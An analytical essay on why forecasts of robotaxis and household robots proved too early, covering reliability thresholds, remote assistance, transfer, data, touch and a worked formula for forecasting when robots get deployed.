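At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction". Some cars halted in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, so passengers were afraid to get out. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that one passenger was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Gioino (2026) reports that some people were trapped for up to two hours.

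Nobody was hurt, but China then stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, and Baidu's Wuhan service remained suspended during the investigation. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that Baidu had not explained the cause four weeks after the stoppage. If a shared fault disables the cars themselves, extra remote advisers cannot help, and the company needs enough people nearby to reach every car.

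Waymo had a smaller problem of this kind in July. Its cars sat in holiday gridlock in San Francisco until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A fleet can therefore run short of advice, working software or battery charge, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

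### A softer threshold, or a hidden gap?

This evidence could mean that the reliability threshold was never as strict as the reliability argument implies. Waymo runs a large service with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, and its remote helpers could be assisting for at most about 4% of driving time. If that much help is enough to make up for the cars' remaining weaknesses, the cars didn't need to be perfect on their own before people could use them.

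On the opposite reading, human help hides how far the machines are from working alone. This fits NEO better, at least while it needs an operator for anything beyond basic chores. It also fits Waymo in emergencies, when some of the help comes from people the company doesn't pay. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco's emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times during the power cut and spent almost three hours on the line. In Austin, police officers have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it contact support. Smith writes that first responders are "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars, and Waymo's staffing figures exclude this work.

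For Waymo's everyday driving, the first reading is better supported, because the limit on helpers' time holds regardless of what the company keeps confidential. But even a small amount of help can be essential. A car that needs ten seconds of advice on every trip uses very little labour, but may be unable to finish any trip without it.

To find out how much its cars depend on human advice, Waymo could replay a random sample of their requests in simulation without the human answer, as it did with safety drivers' takeovers in 2020. The help is mostly a precaution if the cars nearly always find their own way through, but the service depends on it if they often stay where they are or do something dangerous. Minutes of help per hour, which NEO's buyers need to know, would be a useful measure for every fleet if it included the time of recovery crews and emergency services. A fall in that figure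 over several years would mean that the machines were learning to work alone, as long as it was measured on the same routes or chores and didn't come only from dropping the difficult jobs.

Averages would still not show the effects of another power cut, so the figures should include the longest waits in the busiest hour and the number of machines stuck at once. California's utilities regulator already collects some of this information in quarterly data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for its figures and released those from December as an exception.

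## Does the reliability gap explain the missed forecasts?

A reliability gap explains a missed forecast only if the forecaster mistook an early success for a nearly finished product and no other obstacle would have delayed the machine for as long.

### How does a reliability gap mislead a forecaster?

Suppose a robot's success rate at a task rises from zero to 45% in one year and to 90% in the next. A forecaster who extends that line expects 100% in less than three months. But if customers need 99.99%, the robot has only one of the four nines it needs, and each additional nine requires a tenfold cut in failures. It gained about three-quarters of a nine in the second year, so at that pace the other three will take about four more years. The robot seems nine-tenths finished at 90% because each further tenfold cut in failures adds fewer percentage points to the success rate.

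Choosing the best take makes the mistake worse. If a company films 20 attempts and publishes the best one, a robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and a robot that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to. The video therefore hardly helps a viewer tell the two robots apart. If the company filmed one attempt and published it whatever the result, the better robot would be nine times as likely to be shown succeeding.

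Many forecasters also had reasons to sound confident. Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now sells wheeled warehouse robots. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he recalls investors asking why his company bothered with wheels when humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. A founder who gives such investors a cautious date may lose their money to a founder who promises an earlier one.

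*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true. If each forecast had independently been as likely to be too cautious as too bold, the chance of all 18 being too bold would be about one in 260,000. The true odds are less extreme because the forecasters influenced one another and Brooks has long criticised such promises, but random error is still a poor explanation.

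Commercial hype explains why executives announced early dates, but it doesn't explain why the machines came late, so it isn't an alternative to the reliability gap. It also can't account for every mistaken forecast, since Karpathy had nothing to sell when he took his perfect drive around Palo Alto and still thought the cars were nearly ready.

### How fast does reliability improve?

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared progress in driving with progress in software, mathematics and other fields. It measured progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

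For most fields, METR took published benchmark scores and estimated how success falls as tasks get longer. Time horizons for software and reasoning tasks were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Driving needed a different method, which used records kept by owners of Tesla cars:

1. METR took the average distance between disengagements for each version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, and gave city and highway miles equal weight.
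2. It converted distance to time, assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.
3. It multiplied the result by 0.69. A car that fails at random at a constant rate has a 50% chance of failing within 69% of its mean time between failures.

The resulting time horizon doubled about every 20 months. If failures occur at a constant rate, each doubling halves the failures per mile. Adding one more nine of reliability requires a tenfold cut in the failure rate, which takes 3.3 doublings.

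| Time to double | One more nine | Two more nines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 months | 5.5 years | 11 years |

A forecaster who expected cars to improve as fast as software would predict a gain of two nines in reliability about seven years too early. Karpathy's guess of 20 to 30 months per nine at Tesla implies a doubling every six to nine months, two or three times as fast as METR's estimate.

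AI progress on software tasks would also look slow if users demanded the reliability of a car. Where METR lacked detailed scores, it assumed that doubling the time horizon divides the odds of failure by about 1.8. Raising a model from 50% to 99.9% reliability on the same task would then take 11.5 doublings, or nearly four years if each took four months. Companies could sell text AI much sooner because many buyers accepted 50% reliability. This supports the reliability argument's claim about thresholds, even if driving and software improved at the same speed.

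### How far can the driving figure be trusted?

The 20-month figure describes one company that chose an unusually hard version of the problem. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but could not include it, because Waymo doesn't publish usable intervention data. Driving was also the only field where METR used records from real use instead of a benchmark. Benchmark tasks are easier to practise on and to score, so some of the difference may come from comparing tests with real work, rather than digital tasks with physical ones.

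The records are also an imperfect measure of reliability. Volunteers for the FSD Community Tracker choose where to use the software and judge whether each disengagement was critical. It is critical if the driver had to prevent something unsafe, such as running a red light, and non-critical if the car was merely in the wrong lane. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported only 40 miles per critical intervention for city driving alone, up from 21. By July, Fortune (2025) gave about 340 miles for city and highway driving combined. Comparing the 40 and 340 figures would suggest an eightfold improvement in six months, but most of that could come from adding highways.

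Later data are even harder to interpret. Electrek expected version 14 to raise the distance from about 400 miles to between 800 and 1,200. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth describes an apparent twentyfold jump with version 14.1, followed by a fall almost to version 13 levels with 14.2. A real twentyfold gain would equal seven years of progress at METR's rate, and Tesla is unlikely to have made such a gain in one release and lost it in the next. A change in who was driving, or in what they recorded, is a more plausible explanation.

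The tracker would also have given a bad forecast of Tesla's driverless service. In July 2025, it showed FSD driving 340 miles per critical disengagement, while American drivers averaged 530,000 miles between reported crashes. At 20 months per doubling, FSD would have needed almost 18 years, until 2043, to reach that distance. Tesla began driving without safety monitors in Austin in January 2026. At the July 2025 rate, its first 3.1 million unsupervised miles would have included about 9,100 moments when a driver needed to step in, but federal records list 43 crashes for the whole robotaxi service, most of them at very low speed.

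The forecast would have failed because most critical disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and because Tesla needed the cars to work only in part of Austin, not wherever its customers drove. The slow trend may still hold for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

### Could robots simply fail to transfer?

Epoch AI argues that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to perform a learned task with new objects, in new places or in new variants. It advises readers not to assume that a robot can do this unless its makers have shown that it can.

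Epoch AI's evidence includes robots that succeed but have no obvious use. In one laboratory, a robot inserted four kinds of connector, including USB and HDMI, with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds for each. Nobody has shown a robot wiring up the inside of a computer, where cables bend and there is little room. The battery maker CATL has deployed humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, with a claimed success rate of 99%. These robots can be useful despite the lower success rate because they do the same job every time.

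Other demonstrations are just as narrow. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Epoch AI that it had trained on that particular lock. A ByteDance robot threads shoelaces with 83% success, but the company hasn't shown it doing so with other shoes. More practice on the same lock or shoe could add several nines to either robot's reliability without making the robot any more useful.

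One of Epoch AI's examples is evidence that poor transfer to new settings does not fully explain the missed forecasts. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, it did nearly as well as a version trained in those homes, but it often failed on the first try. Better transfer would not remove most of these failures, because the version trained in those homes had them too.

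### Are robots short of data?

Ken Goldberg, whose Dex-Net robot could pick up unfamiliar objects in 2019, attributes the delay to a shortage of robot data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset he knew of from remote-controlled robots covered about one year. At that rate of collection, robot data would take 100,000 years to catch up.

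Goldberg doubts that simulation or YouTube videos can provide the training data robots need. Simulation is good enough for flying and walking, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. He recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and then collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on more data or on conventional engineering.

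The 100,000-year figure depends on data collection not speeding up, but companies soon began collecting faster. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recorded handling, or about 31 years. By April 2026, Generalist had more than 500,000 hours, or 57 years. If the collection kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would pass 100,000 years in about 2031. Goldberg might not count most of this data, because it comes from people wearing recording devices and contains no robot commands.

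The recordings seem to help anyway. With about an hour of robot data per task, Generalist's April model averaged 99% success on tasks that included folding boxes and packing phones. The previous model averaged 64%, and models without pretraining averaged 19%. The failure rate fell from 36% to 1% in five months, a gain of more than one and a half nines, although improvements to the training method also contributed.

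Generalist chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that others don't reach 99% and that some jobs need a higher success rate. Its longest run, 1,800 blocks packed without help, supports a rate of at least 99.8%, by the rule for flawless trials. Its 86 T-shirts in a row support a minimum of only 96.6%. The results suggest that robots stayed below 99% on simple tasks because they had too little data, and that companies can make up the shortage quickly. They don't show how much data it would take to reach 99.9% or 99.99%.

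### Do robots lack a sense of touch?

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, however much they have. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with around 1,000 in each fingertip, and video records none of what they detect.

In an experiment that Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after people had good ways to record and transmit them, and that nobody has an equivalent for touch. He also doubts that robots should learn to choose each movement directly from what they currently sense, since people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

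The experiment also partly supports the other side, because the woman did eventually light the match, slowly and after many failed tries, using sight and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. If robots are in a similar position, poor touch would appear in their records as low speed and a low success rate, and people would call it a reliability problem. Many useful jobs also need little touch. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinch and an accuracy of one to three centimetres.

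Robot hands have improved least where Brooks's argument implies progress would be slowest. The most common gripper still has two parallel fingers, as it did in the 1970s. The clear progress of the past eight years has been in suction cups, which passively adapt to a surface and need no sense of touch.

### Cost, rules and the time it takes to spread

Even a reliable machine needs buyers, factories and permission before it can be deployed at scale. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that forecasters confuse four speeds. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to lead to solid laboratory demonstrations. Hype can spread within months. Large-scale deployment usually takes 20 years or more, and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of wide use. A forecaster who sees a research field change every six months may expect factories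 and customers to change as quickly.

Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, and first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. These dates give a fair idea of how long the whole process takes, but they don't show which obstacle made it take so long.

Interact Analysis found that the obstacles to picking robots were mostly commercial, including cost. Regulation and public tolerance are harder to treat as causes separate from reliability, because they often change in response to failures. Waymo voluntarily paused freeway driving in May 2026, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed a ban that November, after the cars had resumed freeway driving and entered more construction zones. China stopped issuing permits after Baidu's fleet froze in traffic.

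Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, written by the head of a data company, reports that researchers used about 20 hours of video to train a surgical robot to stitch tissue by itself. In hospitals, surgeons still control every movement of the same robots. The article attributes this to reliability, since a failure during surgery is unacceptable. A hospital's lawyers and regulators would probably give the same reason, so treating law and reliability as separate causes of delay would count one problem twice.

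### Are transfer failures and long-tail failures the same thing?

The simple model of the long tail assumes that a machine fails in every type of situation it hasn't met before, so nothing it learned in other situations transfers. If transfer were perfect, rare situations would cause no more failures than common ones.

A machine's failure rate can be written as

f = u × g + (1 − u) × e

where u is the share of situations that are new to it, g is its failure rate in those, and e is its failure rate in familiar ones. Engineers who talk about the long tail usually mean that u shrinks slowly. Those who talk about transfer usually mean that g is high. Because the formula multiplies them, halving either one removes the same number of failures.

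Suppose 1% of the items a warehouse robot handles are new to it, and it fails on half of those and on 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.6%. Now suppose 80% of the situations a household robot meets are new to it, and it fails in 40% of those and in 5% of the rest. It fails a third of the time. Both robots fail mostly because something is new, though the warehouse manager would call the problem a long tail and the household robot's owner would call it poor transfer.

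How a robot's failures change over time shows which problem it has. If failures are frequent when it arrives and fade as it learns the building, the problem is transferring its skills. If they are rare from the first day but new kinds keep appearing years later, the problem is a long tail. If the same kinds keep recurring in familiar situations, the problem is e, which covers slipping grips, worn parts and, if Brooks is right, missing touch. The tidying robot belongs in this last group, because it did almost as badly in familiar homes as in new ones.

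Waymo's cars fit the second pattern better than the first. Their injury-crash rate differs by less than a factor of two across five areas, so their driving seems to transfer well between cities. But they still mishandle unusual closures and signals.

### Which explanation fits which job?

Comparing five jobs helps to separate the explanations, because the jobs differ in how much harm a failure does, how much the setting varies and how much handling the work needs.

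| Job | Harm from an ordinary failure | Variety | Handling | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | Very little | High | None | Tens of millions of robots in homes |
| City driving | Can be fatal | High, but lower in one mapped area | None | Public driverless service from 2020, later than many forecasts |
| Warehouse picking | Usually money only | Fixed building, new products | Moderate | Useful for chosen items; people do most of the work |
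| Folding laundry | Very little | Low for towels, high for a family's clothes | Moderate | Commercial for towels, not for mixed clothes |
| Cooking | Ruined food, burns or fire | High | High | Separate skills only |

The success of robot vacuums supports the reliability argument. Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Homes vary enormously, so variety alone doesn't keep robots out of them. These robots succeeded because a missed patch of floor does no harm. The dexterity explanation also fits, since a robot vacuum doesn't have to handle objects.

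Driving is the strongest evidence that the reliability gap explains the missed forecasts. A car needs no sense of touch, and Brooks notes that its software controls only steering, engine torque and braking. Waymo also had plenty of driving data and could choose a single set of quiet suburbs, which removed much of the need for its software to work in new places. Waymo still took years to remove the driver. The danger of the remaining failures explains that delay better than a shortage of data or poor performance in new places.

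Driverless mining trucks are weaker evidence for the reliability explanation than they seem, because their deployment also fits the explanation that systems transfer poorly to new settings. Epoch AI reports that companies have deployed thousands of these trucks with very little supervision. Mines keep the public away, as the reliability argument requires, but they are also closed sites with repeated routes, so the trucks have less need to handle new settings.

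**Picking** is hard to explain by reliability alone, because people still do most of the work even though failures rarely do serious harm. Slow arms, high prices and items that grippers couldn't hold all delayed the robots. Reliability still mattered because people had to be paid to help when robots failed, but this was one cost among several.

Laundry fits the transfer explanation best. A bad fold does almost no harm in a hotel or a home, yet robots sell in hotels and not in homes. The main difference is that hotel towels are nearly identical. A shortage of data could also explain this, and so could cost, because a laundry business can run a robot for 16 hours a day.

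Robots would need high reliability to cook, but missing skills are keeping them out of kitchens first. Epoch AI found robots that grill meat, make omelettes or assemble a peanut butter sandwich, usually after a person had prepared the ingredients. Apart from specialised machines, none had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned new recipes from a few examples. Poor transfer, scarce data and weak dexterity are all plausible causes, but this evidence doesn't show which matters most.

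The reliability gap therefore explains missed forecasts best when the machine could already do the whole job but its failures were dangerous, as with driving after about 2012. It explains less about household robots, most of which can't yet do their jobs nine times out of ten in a stranger's home. Epoch AI's broader conclusion, that autonomy works where the setting is controlled or forgiving, covers both cases. A controlled setting reduces the number of new situations, and a forgiving one reduces the harm from each failure.

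### How good were the experts?

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that, within 5.6 years, a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker. That date passed in early 2022, and robots that fold varied clothes are still several times slower than people. The corresponding median for writing simple Python algorithms was 8.2 years, but language models could do this several years before then. The respondents were too optimistic about a harmless physical task and too cautious about a digital one. Reliability thresholds can't explain the laundry error, because the forecast was only about whether a machine could do the work.

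Brooks's record is more detailed. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every year since. He says they held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers had thought him a pessimist.

| Brooks's prediction | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 or later | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
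| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 or later | Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned about ten for 2026 |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 or later | No plausible demonstration by mid-2026, by his account |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 or later | No solid demonstration of even one kind, by his account |
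| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due |

Brooks was at least eight years too pessimistic about driverless taxis in San Francisco. He qualifies this by noting that people still help the cars remotely and that the cars don't always stop where he asks. The remote help is real, but passengers still ride without a driver, so for them the prediction was wrong. In the same scorecard, he called Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel years away from any realistic deployment. It began carrying the public in Austin nine months later, in a small service that still used some safety monitors.

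Most of his predictions are also easy to get right. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, so a forecaster can score well by choosing late dates. The predictions that also give a latest date are more informative, but few of them are about robots.

He was too cautious about driving and too hopeful about robots that climb steps and carry parcels. Driving had a severe reliability threshold but didn't require dexterity, and engineers met that threshold sooner than he, a leading sceptic, expected. They have made less progress on jobs that need dexterity. This is evidence that a severe reliability threshold delays deployment for less time than a missing skill does, though one person's predictions are a small sample.

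### How to forecast a deployment

A forecaster can combine these lessons in one calculation. Let f be the current failure rate, F the highest rate that customers and regulators will accept, and D the time in which the failure rate halves. Let k be the factor by which workarounds, such as remote helpers or a ban on fragile items, cut the failures that matter. The waiting time is

T = D × log₂(f / (kF))

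The work lies in choosing the inputs:

1. **Define the event.** A first paying customer in one suburb and common use across a country may be decades apart.
2. **Check that the machine can do the whole job.** If nobody has shown this, as with cooking, there is no failure rate to extrapolate, and any date is a guess about research.
3. **Set F separately for each kind of failure.** An owner may accept an untidy room once in ten attempts, but not an injury.
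4. **Measure f in the intended setting.** Interventions count as failures. If the only evidence is n successes in a row, use 3/n as the cautious figure.
5. **Estimate D from repeated tests of the same task under the same rules.** Without such tests, try both 7 and 20 months, and treat the result as a rough range.
6. **Estimate k, then add whatever can't start until the machine is reliable,** such as proving its safety or getting a permit.

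One example is a household robot that tidies rooms. The first row starts from the 44% failure rate measured for Figure's robot on three chores in unfamiliar homes, and its target is the 90% reliability that Epoch AI suggested. The other rates are invented for illustration, and the table assumes no workarounds.

| Failure | Rate now | Acceptable rate | Wait if failures halve every 7 months | Wait if they halve every 20 months |
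|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chore not finished | 44% | 10% | 1.2 years | 3.6 years |
| Something broken | 2% | 0.1% | 2.5 years | 7.2 years |
| Someone injured | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 5.8 years | 16.6 years |

The deployment date depends on the slowest row, and a video of a tidy bedroom gives no information about that row. Workarounds can change the date more than faster learning does. If keeping the robot away from fragile objects prevents 95% of breakages, the second wait disappears. If a light, soft body prevents harm in nine in ten contacts that would otherwise cause it, the third wait falls to between 3.9 and 11 years. Remote operators who finish half of the failed chores would shorten only the first wait, which was already the shortest.

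If T is negative, reliability is no longer the obstacle, and the forecaster should look at price, permission and production instead. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. UBTech planned to make 10,000 humanoids in 2026, and a hundred companies each making that many a year would need 13 years to supply those homes. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for complex hardware. A fleet growing at that rate would take about seven years to grow tenfold.

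D is usually the weakest input, and a single new measurement can improve it. If Figure repeated its test in 30 other unfamiliar homes a year later and the failure rate had fallen from 44% to 22%, D would be 12 months for those chores. That would be a better basis for a forecast than any comparison with cars or software, but it would cover only failures to finish a chore. Breakages and injuries need separate counts, because a robot can learn to finish more chores and still break things or hurt people just as often.
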